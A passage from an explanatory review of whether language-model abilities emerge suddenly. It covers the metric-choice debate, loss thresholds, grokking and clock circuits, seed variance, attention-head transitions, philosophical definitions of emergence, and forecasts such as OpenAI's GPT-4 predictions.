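Berti and colleagues object that the graph of these results has a logarithmic vertical scale, on which a rise from 10% to 100% takes up no more room than one from 1% to 10%. They say the jump would still appear on a linear scale. This is true, but the formula itself implies a steep rise in accuracy, so finding one doesn't count against it. Their objection to edit distance, that fewer wrong tokens may not mean better arithmetic, is harder to answer. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 is off by 7,000 but has an edit distance of only one token.

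The second test covered BIG-Bench, where Schaeffer and colleagues had to rely mostly on published scores. They reasoned that jumps reflecting real changes in the models should appear under any reasonable metric. Their "emergence score" divides the gap between a model family's best and worst results by the typical change in score from one model size to the next. Of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics, at most five showed possible emergence. They also checked a list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand. It included only four metrics, and more than 92% of the cases used either exact match or the all-or-nothing multiple-choice grade.

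Berti and colleagues object that the cutoff for the emergence score, which they give as 100, was far too strict. They imagine four models of increasing size that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. Most people would call the last step a jump, but the emergence score is only 8.5, which is the 85-point gap between best and worst divided by the median step of 10. Four models whose results rose in a straight line would have an emergence score of 3. The objection is a good one, but the range their survey suggests for possible emergence, 20 to 100, would also exclude this example.

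The 92% figure doesn't depend on the cutoff, since it comes from Wei's list. But it's hard to interpret without knowing how often researchers used those two metrics. If they had used them to score nearly every task, nearly every jump would have appeared on those metrics, whatever its cause.

Rescoring the same answers avoids this problem, and this was possible for LaMDA because its outputs were public. Schaeffer and colleagues took tasks where LaMDA's multiple-choice grade jumped and applied the Brier score instead, and the jumps disappeared. The Brier score penalises the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the true answer. On a question with two options, raising the probability of the right one from 0.49 to 0.51 reduces the penalty only from 0.26 to 0.24.

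For the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately created jumps. They chose image models because, as far as they knew, nobody had reported sudden abilities in them. One set of networks compressed and reconstructed photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. Other networks classified handwritten characters, and their accuracy on single characters rose steadily. Accuracy appeared to jump when a network got credit only for classifying several characters in a row correctly.

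These experiments show that a metric can produce a jump, but they can't show that a metric caused any particular jump in a language model. Schaeffer and colleagues write that some claimed abilities appear to be mirages, but say they have not shown that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

### Exact answers and partial credit

Wei and colleagues had already raised the question of metrics in their 2022 paper. They measured the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks and found that it improved even among small models whose scores stayed near the level of guessing. The two sides therefore agree that small models often improved in ways the scores didn't show, but they disagree about how many jumps this explains and how much it matters.

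Wei replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that for many tasks people want the exact answer. An answer of 37 to 15 + 23 may be closer to 38 than −2.591 is, but neither is useful, and any rule for giving them partial credit would be arbitrary. On this view, users see a real change when a model starts getting sums right, even if the probabilities shifted gradually beforehand.

Wei also argued that some jumps remain when answers get partial credit. The 2022 paper rescored three tasks that require a written answer, using every metric BIG-Bench offered, including BLEU and ROUGE, which reward partial overlap with the wording of the correct answer. Scores on all the metrics rose sharply at the same scale. But BLEU and ROUGE can themselves produce jumps. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, ROUGE fell steeply when the error rate per token rose only from 0.05 to 0.1. BLEU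 multiplies its scores for matching runs of up to four words, so it can give a perfect three-word answer a score of zero.

Wei's example of transliteration is stronger. The task is to convert between ordinary spelling and the International Phonetic Alphabet, and the loss curve bends sharply at the same scale where the score rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues derive jumps in score from a loss that changes smoothly, so a bend in the loss means this jump can't be entirely due to the metric.

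Wei also points to tasks on which models get worse over several increases in size before they suddenly improve. The formula p^L can't produce this pattern from steady progress, because accuracy rises whenever p does. Similarly, writing out intermediate steps made small models worse and large ones much better. Wei thinks this is because small models can't sustain a long chain of reasoning, so the steps they write lead to wrong answers.

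*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that models repeatedly switched between ways of behaving during training when given specially designed tests. The switches remained when the researchers replaced right-or-wrong scoring with a continuous measure, the probability of the correct answer minus that of the incorrect one, so the choice of metric can't explain them. However, performance was stable on ten common datasets, and switches within one training run differ from a jump in ability between small and large models.

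In the Windows on Theory post *Emergent abilities and grokking*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts much of the Stanford argument but doesn't think it explains emergence away. He compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. With practice, the athlete's jumps get steadily higher, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises abruptly. If the jumps vary around their average with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, the athlete clears the hurdle about 2% of the time when the average is 90 centimetres, half the time at 100 and about 98% of the time at 110. A coach who recorded only whether the athlete cleared the hurdle would miss the steady progress and see almost nothing but failures until the average approached one metre.

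Measuring gradual improvement can show that a model is approaching success on a task only if we know what level of performance the task requires. Barak argues that for many real tasks nobody knows this. A long piece of reasoning succeeds only if nearly every step is right, so its success rate rises steeply as accuracy per step improves, much as p^L does when p is the accuracy on each of L steps. But people often can't divide a complex task into simpler, predictable steps until somebody has solved it. A developer might predict a new model's loss precisely and still not know which tasks it will solve that a model trained with a tenth of the compute couldn't.

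### A threshold in the loss

Loss may be a better guide than model size to when abilities appear. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. The three trained on the most text, between 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens each, had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. The researchers saved a copy of each model roughly every 43 billion tokens to test on 12 benchmarks.

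Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whether they were small and trained for a long time or larger and trained briefly. This helps explain why compute thresholds varied so much between model families. For instance, Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less training compute. Du and colleagues attribute this to more training tokens and better data filtering.

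On eight of the benchmarks, such as reading comprehension and common-sense questions, scores improved from the start as loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a similar set of Chinese exam questions called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems. On these, the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. The threshold was about the same for all four, despite the differences in language and format.

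Du and colleagues then checked whether the metric caused the pattern. For MMLU and C-Eval, they replaced accuracy with the average probability of the correct option, which changes continuously. This measure also started to improve only at the threshold. They didn't run the same check on the mathematics problems, so exact match might still explain part of the pattern there.

The result seemed less clear with the Brier score, because that score also improved before the threshold. Du and colleagues explain how this can happen without the model learning anything about the questions. If each of four options is correct equally often, a model that always gives option A a probability of 1 has a Brier penalty of 0 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, for an average of 1.5. A model that always gives every option 0.25 has a penalty of 0.75. Moving from the first strategy to the second makes a model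 less overconfident and halves its penalty, but the model is no better at identifying the right answer. Only a penalty below 0.75 shows progress on the task.

This casts doubt on the LaMDA test. Du and colleagues estimated the penalty for pure guessing on each of the four tasks Schaeffer and colleagues had plotted. Their argument depends on the assumption that the plots divide the penalty by the number of options. By that estimate, only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing. The smaller models' smooth improvement would then have been improvement at guessing, and the ability would still have appeared only at the largest size.

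Tests on knowledge give similar evidence. In a 2025 experiment that Berti and colleagues describe, Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. They found sharp transitions in how well models learned the biographies, both as the models grew and as the share of biographies increased. The transitions appeared in the loss on held-out biographies, so all-or-nothing scoring couldn't have caused them.

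Loss depends on the training text and on how the developer divides it into tokens, so the threshold of 2.2 doesn't carry over to other models. Loss also doesn't always predict ability. Berti and colleagues cite an experiment in which two models predicted text equally well but differed dramatically on the tasks of interest.

### Sharpness and unpredictability

The definition that started the debate combines two claims, which Schaeffer and colleagues call sharpness and unpredictability. Sharpness means that an ability seems to go from absent to present almost at once. Unpredictability means that nobody could have known in advance at what scale this would happen. Either can occur without the other. For example, water at sea level starts to boil sharply, but at a known temperature.

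The experiment by Du and colleagues shows the reverse case. Past the threshold, scores on the four harder benchmarks rose gradually, without a leap. But the experiment also included 28 smaller models, trained on up to 500 billion tokens each, and all of them scored close to guessing on those benchmarks. Someone with only these models could have plotted a very accurate curve of their loss and still found no sign in their scores that anything would change at a loss of 2.2. The threshold became visible only after larger training runs had crossed it.

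Berti and colleagues report a similar result from a large statistical study by Sun and Wang (2025), which analysed 1,186 openly available models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition on any of the twelve. Pooling models from many developers could blur thresholds that occur at different sizes in different families, so this is weaker evidence against sharp transitions than the sample sizes might lead one to think. Gains became unpredictable beyond about 7 billion parameters on the easier benchmarks and 84 billion on the harder ones, and scores fell on three of the harder benchmarks.

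The formula p^L explains sharpness well in the cases it fits, such as GPT-3's arithmetic. To predict with it, a forecaster needs to know how p will grow on the task in question, how many steps the task takes and how much errors at one step affect the others. Small errors in estimating p can produce large errors in predicted accuracy. If a forecaster expects the next model to get each step of a 100-step task right with probability 0.99, the formula gives a success rate of 37%. If the true probability is 0.98, the model will succeed only 13% of the time, and if it is 0.995, 61% of the time. A forecaster knows how long the answer is in four-digit addition, but nobody has a comparable figure for running a laboratory.

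A smooth metric is also easier to find once the results are known. In a LessWrong discussion of *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, one critic noted that researchers had picked accuracy for its own sake, before they knew how scores would change with scale, but edit distance was chosen after the jumps had been seen. Someone who has already seen a steadily rising curve can always find a way to turn it into a straight line. The critic later asked what anyone had successfully predicted with such measures in the two and a half years since. Another participant replied that partial credit for nearly correct answers is a natural idea, which people might have used from the start if marking exams that way were cheaper. That participant also predicted that edit distance and the Brier score would continue to show smooth progress on most benchmarks.

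Even if that prediction holds, smooth progress on a metric is useful for forecasting an ability only if the two are closely related. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) examines this for the task of unscrambling the letters of a word. Exact match jumped, while edit distance improved steadily at first and then levelled off. But edit distance barely distinguished easy words from hard ones and wasn't closely correlated with exact match. The paper also concludes that converting another smooth measure back into exact-match accuracy would be too noisy to be useful. A flat average can also be misleading. As Berti and colleagues summarise this work, scores on easier and harder questions can follow opposing curves as models grow, so the average looks flat.

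Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024) reports that researchers disagreed about the Stanford result. Sanmi Koyejo, its senior author, said that the transition "is much more predictable than people give it credit for". Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, objected that the paper doesn't explain how to tell in advance which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when. "So in that sense, these abilities are still unpredictable," she said. Koyejo is right that a well-chosen metric can show progress that exact match misses. But Li's objection stands, because the paper rescored existing models and did not forecast the scores of models not yet built.

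The difference matters most for dangerous abilities. A participant in the LessWrong discussion compared the claim that language models will suddenly become competent hackers at 10^28 operations of training compute with the claim that they will do so at some level nobody can predict. Both describe a sharp change, but the first would give governments and companies a date to prepare for. A measure by which hacking skill grows smoothly would help them only if they knew beforehand to use it and what level to worry about.

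Rylan Schaeffer, the paper's lead author, drew a much larger conclusion in Stanford HAI's *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023). AGI might have huge consequences, he said, "but if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". His experiments don't support this. With arithmetic, he and his colleagues had the right answers, a sensible way to count errors and a large model that could already do the sums. To see AGI coming in the same way, researchers would need a smooth measure of progress toward it and would have to know what value is enough, but they don't agree on what AGI is.

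A flat score doesn't show that AGI will arrive without warning either. Researchers may only be using a poor measure, and a better one might show progress early enough to give warning. Some are looking for such measures inside the networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work, including research on internal precursors of sudden transitions. Wei proposed a more direct test, which is to use the loss and accuracy of many small models to predict a large model's loss, convert that prediction into an exact-match score, and compare it with the large model's actual score. When he wrote his reply, he had seen no substantial evidence that this would work.

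## What happens inside a network when an ability appears?

Researchers found some of the first internal signs that an ability was about to appear in networks small enough to analyze in detail. In studies from 2022 and 2023, they chose artificial tasks on which a network does no better than guessing for most of its training and then improves abruptly. These jumps occur as a single network trains for longer, whereas the disputed jumps in language models were between smaller and larger models, so the two may have different causes.

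### Hidden progress on parity

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained networks to compute parity. The network receives a string of, say, 50 random bits and must output whether the number of ones among three particular bits is odd or even. The training data doesn't identify the three bits, and there are 19,600 possible sets. A set with only two of the right bits predicts the answer no better than chance, so a partly correct guess gives no sign of being close. Many kinds of network learned the task anyway, usually after a long plateau in which their error barely changed.

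Barak and colleagues found strong evidence that training does not find the right bits by random search. If it did, a few runs would finish almost at once, but none did in a million trials. Runs that began with the same weights but used different examples took similar amounts of time. Widening the network, which would be like running more searches in parallel if the search were random, stopped helping beyond a certain point.

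In fact, the first gradient already contains a faint trace of the answer. It pushes the weights on the three relevant bits slightly differently from the rest, and training amplifies the difference. Barak and colleagues analysed a simplified network exactly. Its input bits, coded as +1 or −1, come in three equal groups with one relevant bit in each. The network computes a weighted sum for each group and multiplies the three sums. If all the weights start at 1 and data are unlimited, only the weights on the relevant bits change, and each grows at the rate

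dw/dt = w²

The larger the weight, the faster it grows. Suppose that each group has 100 bits. The 99 irrelevant ones add noise of about 10 to the group's sum, which drowns out the relevant bit until w reaches a similar size. Solving the equation gives this course of training:

| Share of training time elapsed | Weight on each relevant bit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 50.0% |
| 50% | 2 | 50.2% |
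| 80% | 5 | 53% |
| 90% | 10 | 66% |
| 95% | 20 | 94% |
| 97.5% | 40 | Over 99.9% |

Halfway through, the weights have doubled, but it would take a very large test to distinguish the network's answers from guesses. In ordinary networks, Barak and colleagues could see progress during the plateau by measuring how far the weights had moved from their starting values. The movement looked different in networks trained on random labels, where there was no pattern to learn.

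### Delayed generalisation

In 2022, researchers at OpenAI reported that a small network could memorise its training examples and then, long afterwards, suddenly begin to answer new ones correctly. They called this "grokking", Robert Heinlein's word for deep understanding. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens inside one such network.

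They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, which means adding two numbers and subtracting 113 if the sum is 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and tested the network on the rest. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on unseen pairs until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%.

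The trained network adds much as one might on a clock with 113 hours. To add a and b, turn the hand by a, then by b, and see where it points. A full turn brings the hand back to zero, which takes care of the subtraction. The network uses five such clocks, whose hands turn at different speeds. It represents each number by sines and cosines and combines them with a school identity, where w is the speed of the hand:

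cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

The network then computes cos(w(a+b−c)) for every possible answer c, which equals 1 when c is right. It adds up the values from the five clocks, and the right answer gets the highest total. When Nanda and colleagues erased the five speeds, or frequencies, from the network's output, its performance fell to chance. Erasing everything else slightly improved performance.

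Knowing the mechanism, they could go back and look for it at earlier stages of training. They measured how well the network did on all pairs using only the five frequencies, and how well it did on the training pairs without them. Training turned out to have three phases:

- **Memorisation (up to pass 1,400).** The network learns the training pairs by heart and doesn't use the five frequencies.
- **Circuit formation (1,400 to 9,400).** The ordinary scores stay flat. But the network gets better when it uses only the five frequencies and worse without them, because the clocks are gradually taking over from memory.
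- **Cleanup (9,400 to 14,000).** Weight decay, a rule that keeps shrinking the weights, removes the memorised answers, which need larger weights than the clocks. Only now does the score on unseen pairs jump.

Later work supports this explanation. According to Barez and colleagues, Varma and colleagues treated grokking as a competition between a memorising mechanism and a more efficient general one. They predicted from this that a network could also lose its ability to generalise, and then showed that this happens.

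But the measures that reveal the hidden phase would not have helped anyone forecast it, because computing them requires knowing the five frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues got from the finished network. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers usually analyse the completed mechanism first, then apply the measure to earlier copies of the network. Nanda and colleagues say they have no theory of when the jump will come, and their analysis took a great deal of manual work even for a network with a single layer.

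### One size, many seeds

Researchers who study scaling usually train one model at each size and plot the scores. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of small models at each size, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. In the main experiment, they trained 200 transformers of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

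The smallest models all failed. At many larger sizes, the models split into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group. The share that succeeded rose gradually with model size, but the most common score jumped from low to high at one size.

Suppose a model's chance of success at five successive sizes is 5%, 20%, 45%, 75% and 95%. A researcher who trains one model per size sees only one success or failure at each. About 70% of the time, every model below some size will fail and every model from that size up will succeed, as if the ability had switched on at a threshold. The apparent threshold will be the fourth size in 30% of all cases, the third in 24% and another size in 16%. This could explain some of the variation in thresholds between the model families that Wei and colleagues compared in 2022, though differences in training data also matter.

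Zhao and colleagues also found a real threshold. Highly successful runs first appeared when models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, and models with one layer failed however wide they were. But this minimum was smaller than the size at which most runs succeeded, so a single failed run can't show whether the model was too small or failed by chance.

The split also bears on the dispute over metrics. Zhao and colleagues rescored the addition models with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer, and the models still fell into two groups. All-or-nothing scoring therefore can't fully explain the split.

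Nobody can afford to train a large language model hundreds of times, so Zhao and colleagues instead took Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of openly available models, and randomized the weights of the final attention layer and the output layer. They then trained each model further on a mix of news text and questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, with 80 random restarts per mix. When MMLU made up 5% of the mix, most of the 0.5-billion-parameter models scored near zero. At 10%, they split into a group near zero and a group at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 scored around 25% or higher. The 1.5-billion-parameter models already did so at 10%.

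This is weaker evidence than the addition experiment. A model that scores near zero on a four-option test isn't giving valid answers, so the groups differ mainly in whether they learned the format, and much less in what they know. Also, restarting the last layers only approximates training from scratch. Still, the training losses of the 80 models formed one smooth cluster, with no sign of the split in their MMLU results.

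A larger model can also apply a wrong rule more consistently. In another experiment, small transformers learned to turn statements into questions, for example "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" This example fits two rules, moving the main auxiliary verb to the front or moving the first one. For "The dog that can swim will bark", only moving the main auxiliary gives "Will the dog that can swim bark?" Three-layer models got about 70% of such test cases right, applying neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models got 100%, but some got 0% because they had learned the wrong rule.

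### Attention patterns in Pythia

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the internal change behind such successes in language models trained on ordinary text. They focused on attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine which earlier tokens it draws on. For each token, a head gives a weight to that token and each one before it, with the weights adding up to 1, and passes on information in those proportions.

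They used Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and ten seeds of each. Pythia's developers had saved 154 copies of every model over its 143,000 training steps, so the researchers could search for the first copy that gave the right next token. They tried four tasks:

| Task | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Copying | Finish the second run of a sequence, such as 1 to 9 followed by 1 to 8 |
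| Repetition in context | Complete "atten" with "tion" after seeing the word earlier |
| Pattern completion | Give the next number in a numbered list |
| Finding the recipient | Name Mary when she and John are together and John gives something to someone |

Some of the smaller models never learned to copy, but at 160 million and at 410 million parameters, the models from all ten random seeds did. Models of the same size learned at very different points in training, although larger models learned earlier on average. Finding the recipient was harder, and at around 124 million parameters, the models from most seeds often failed. When a model did learn a task, the probability it gave to the right token rose abruptly between one saved copy and the next, usually 1,000 steps apart. Probability is a continuous measure, so the choice of metric didn't create the jump.

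Attention patterns changed at the same moment. In the copying task, two heads that had spread their attention almost evenly became specialised. One now attended to the previous token and the other to the token the model had to copy, both of which the task requires.

To test whether these changes caused the new ability, Baherwani and colleagues took the last copy of a model that failed and the first that succeeded. They gave both the same prompt and replaced the attention weights of one head at a time in the earlier copy with those from the later copy, leaving everything else unchanged. They then replaced the weights of the 16 heads that had most raised the probability of the right answer, all at once, and the earlier copy recovered most of the later one's performance. Transplanting fewer heads helped less, so the ability depended on many heads.

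This is much better evidence than a coincidence in timing, because the researchers changed only the attention patterns. It shows that the patterns were the last missing piece. It doesn't show how long the other pieces had been in place, because the two copies of the model were saved one right after the other. A forecaster couldn't have used this method, because the patterns came from a model that could already do the task.

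Further experiments suggest that heads take so long to find the right pattern because there are so many possible ones. In one task, which again uses parity, each of 16 output bits depends on three of 16 input bits. The loss fell in steps, and at the one step that the researchers examined closely, two heads had just begun attending to the right inputs for one output bit. With 32 input bits, the networks almost never learned the task within 10,000 steps of training, except when each output bit depended on a single input bit or on all of them.

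In another task, networks had to predict rows in which each cell changes according to its neighbours. When the rows had 512 cells, the networks made no progress in 10,000 steps, but nudging their attention toward the right cells made them start learning almost immediately. The difficulty was finding the relevant cells, which gets harder as the text or sequence gets longer.

Architecture also affects how well a network learns a task. MLP-Mixer, a network that combines positions by a fixed learned rule instead of attention, learned the parity task about ten times as fast as a transformer but did worse on the rows of cells. A new design could therefore make some abilities appear earlier without extra compute, and thresholds measured on transformers might not apply to it.

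Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether any of this holds for larger models or more complex abilities. All their Pythia models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the tasks were simple. They also defined each ability by a single prompt, because models learned different prompts for the same task at different times. In the 410-million-parameter models, the sets of 16 important heads for different copying prompts overlapped by 23% on average, compared with the 5% expected by chance. That is still far from the overlap expected if all copying used one shared mechanism.

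### Is this emergence in the scientific sense?

Anderson's essay *More Is Different* (1972) inspired Wei and colleagues' use of the word "emergence". Anderson accepted that all matter, including the matter in our minds and bodies, obeys the same fundamental laws, but he denied that scientists could work out everything else from those laws. He wrote that "entirely new laws, concepts, and generalizations are necessary" at each level of complexity, and that psychology is not just applied biology.

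His main example was broken symmetry, in which a large system loses a symmetry that its underlying laws have. The laws governing the atoms in a piece of iron favour no direction, but when the iron becomes a magnet, the atoms' magnetic fields line up in one direction. Physicists can then describe the magnet by the strength and direction of its overall field, without keeping track of each atom.

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that that simpler description is the essential part of emergence, and that most AI researchers who write about emergence have missed it. They require at least a set of new, coarser variables that predict the system's behavior without the underlying details. An engineer who studies flowing water, for instance, uses quantities such as pressure and ignores the positions of the molecules. They consider a sudden change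 neither necessary nor sufficient. For example, a computer program may start working only when its last piece is in place, but they don't count that as emergence.

They consider trained networks a difficult case, because training adjusts every component to fit a vast body of human text. A new ability might come from a simpler internal organisation, or training might have built it in piece by piece. Behaviour alone can't distinguish these, so one has to look inside. They list five kinds of evidence, at least some of which should be present:

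- a new organisation that appears as the system grows
- an abrupt transition to a new organisation
- compressed internal representations that the system uses
- new basic elements for encoding regularities
- the use of abilities from one task in a different one

The clock network comes close to meeting this standard. Five frequencies replace a description of more than 200,000 weights, and when Nanda and colleagues computed the outputs from those frequencies alone, the test loss fell. The Pythia results meet the standard less well. "Attend to the previous token" is a simple description of what one head does, but nobody has shown that a few such descriptions predict the behaviour of the whole model. Zhao and colleagues measured outcomes across seeds, which can't show whether the standard is met.

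In a better-known case, a transformer trained only on moves from the board game Othello formed an internal representation of the board. This looks like a simpler model of the data, but another study found that the representation amounted to a large collection of separate rules of thumb. Krakauer and colleagues therefore regard the case as uncertain.

They also distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence. A capability is success at some kind of task. Emergent intelligence is the use of a few simplified concepts to solve a broad range of problems, often by analogy. Physicists, for example, use the inverse square law for gravity, electric charge and sound. A calculator is highly capable at arithmetic, but it can't adapt its methods to a new kind of problem. In their view, language models have at best shown emergent capability.

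They wrote this in September 2025, before AI helped to solve several famous problems in mathematics. Those results make the comparison with calculators look too dismissive. But they don't refute the distinction, which allows for brute force solving problems that also have elegant solutions, and a proof alone doesn't show how efficiently a system found it. The distinction has little effect on most AGI forecasts, which concern what a system can do. It matters more for a definition like Chollet's, which requires efficient learning.

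In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, Havlík (2025), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues instead that language models have genuinely emergent abilities, just as physical and biological systems have emergent properties. He reasons that nobody can derive what a whole network will do from the simple rules its neurons follow. He borrows a test from the philosopher Mark Bedau, "underivability except by simulation". A system meets it if, for example, the only way to find its state after a million steps is to run all million. For a neural network, this means training it.

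Havlík cites a 2021 finding that changing one starting weight by about 10^(−10) can affect the result as much as choosing new values for all of them. He also treats grokking as a sign of emergence, and cites a 2025 study that found grokking during the training of a large language model, where it occurred at different times for different subjects.

If he is right, nobody can calculate in advance what a particular training run will produce, but statistical forecasts are still possible. Meteorologists can't say whether it will rain on a given day next year, but they know how often it rains at that time of year. The success rates that Zhao and colleagues measured are similar regularities, even though the outcome for a single seed looks random.

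In *Emergence*, a review that covers fields from physics to sociology, McKenzie (2025) uses a less demanding definition, under which a property is emergent if the whole has it and the individual parts don't. By this definition, the clock network's ability to add is clearly emergent, as is almost anything useful that a network does. McKenzie finds that nobody has established whether discontinuity or unpredictability is necessary or sufficient for emergence. Krakauer and colleagues and Havlík also reject defining emergence by jumps on a graph. So a forecaster who knows that an ability is emergent in any of these senses still knows little about whether it will arrive suddenly.

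### Early signals and probabilities

Forecasting an ability requires a signal that is available before it appears. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports such a signal for induction heads. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current text and predict that the same continuation will follow. For example, if "attention" appeared earlier, they help the model complete "atten" with "tion". The paper uses an earlier development in the same circuit to forecast a calibrated range of times for the heads' emergence in each training run. The method passed a blind test whose rules the researchers had fixed beforehand. To measure how often it gave false alarms, they also created runs in which the ability could not develop, by removing data or changing the architecture.

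This is an advance on the grokking measures, which researchers worked out from the finished network. But the researchers already knew what induction heads were and could look for their precursor. They could use the same approach to detect early that a familiar mechanism is forming in a new model. Nobody knows which precursor to measure for an ability that no model has yet had.

Without such a signal, forecasters can get only a probability from experiments like Zhao and colleagues', and estimating it takes many runs. If three of ten seeds succeed, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Developers of the largest models usually can't repeat a full training run ten times, so they would have to estimate the rate from smaller models and assume the trend continues.

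Chance in a single training run also matters less when many companies are trying. Suppose five companies each train a model with a 30% chance of gaining some ability. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. A forecast of when the first model will gain an ability can therefore be more confident than a forecast about any one company's next model. But the companies use similar data and methods, so they could all lack something the ability requires, in which case all five would fail.

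## Can a model's abilities be predicted before it is trained?

Developers usually can't repeat their largest training runs, so they try to forecast the results from smaller ones. In the standard method, they first train a series of small models, fit a scaling law and extend it to estimate the large model's loss. They then fit a second curve that relates loss to the score on some task, and use it to predict the large model's score.

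The second curve is often S-shaped, for example:

score = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here L is the loss, b is the score from guessing, a is the largest possible gain over guessing, L₀ is the loss at which a model has made half that gain, and k sets how steeply the score rises as the loss falls. On a test with four options, b is 0.25. If a = 0.7, L₀ = 2.2 and k = 10, a model with a loss of 2.2 will score 60%. If that loss is an estimate that could be off by 0.05 in either direction, the true score could be anywhere from 51% to 69%. Every model with a loss above 2.5 scores within 4 points of guessing, so a developer who has only such models can barely tell where the rise will begin.

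### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

The best-known public forecast of this kind is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, and without using partial results, the company predicted the model's final loss on internal code kept out of the training data. It did this by fitting a scaling law with an irreducible term to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The prediction was very accurate.

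OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a test that asks for short Python functions. Here it skipped the loss and extrapolated from compute directly, using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute:

−average of log(pass rate) = α·C^(−k)

On a logarithmic scale, a rise in the pass rate from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as one from 10% to 100%, so early progress is visible. But zero has no logarithm, so OpenAI could use only problems that every model solved at least once in a large number of attempts. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and registered its predictions before GPT-4's training ended. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate. OpenAI reports that the others were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

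This prediction was made in advance and extrapolated far beyond the much smaller models it was based on. It covered problems that those models could sometimes solve but left out the hardest ones, where a warning of new abilities would be most useful.

The same report describes a task on which the trend reversed. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that in this task, called Hindsight Neglect, a model must judge whether a bet was worth taking given the odds. Someone with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $10 should decline, even if he would have won. The prompt starts with solved examples in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost, so judging by the odds and judging by the outcome give the same answers. The model then gets a bet where the two methods give different answers. Larger models had done worse on this task than smaller ones, so anyone extending the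 trend would have expected GPT-4 to do worse still, but it did much better. OpenAI concluded that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict".

### Why low loss doesn't fix the score

All-or-nothing scoring can hide gradual progress on long answers, but many of the benchmarks that are hard to predict are multiple-choice. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found a separate cause for these in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). The team, which included all three researchers who wrote the 2023 paper on metrics, studied five model families on twelve benchmarks. They followed individual questions through each step of the calculation that turns a model's probabilities into a score.

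At each step, they measured how closely the result tracked training compute across the models in a family. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log probability of the right answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. The next step keeps only the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, which cut the share of questions above 0.75 to 40%. Marking each answer right or wrong reduced the share further.

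The wrong options make multiple-choice scores hard to predict. Suppose that a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4. If it divides the other 0.6 equally among three wrong options, it answers correctly, but if it puts all 0.6 on one of them, it gets the question wrong. To predict the score, a forecaster has to predict the probability of each wrong option on each question.

Larger models tend to assign higher probabilities to both the right and wrong options. A small model might give the right answer a probability of 0.001 and the most likely wrong option 0.0005, while a larger one gives them 0.1 and 0.2. The right answer is now a hundred times more likely, yet the larger model gets the question wrong. Averaging over many questions doesn't cancel out these effects. The 2023 paper used the Brier score to smooth out jumps, but this doesn't restore the link between score and compute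 either, because the Brier score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

How often a model ranks the right answer first isn't always hard to predict. Yue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models*, measured how often 24 models gave the highest probability to the correct next token in ordinary text. That share rose with model size along a smooth curve of the same form OpenAI used for HumanEval. This suggests that the difficulty comes from the few wrong answers offered with a specific question, which test writers often choose because they are tempting.

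Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, counted how often the second step works. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores on only 18 of them (39%) followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. As models improved, scores on the other 28 fell, rose and then fell, jumped, varied too much to show a clear curve, or had no trend.

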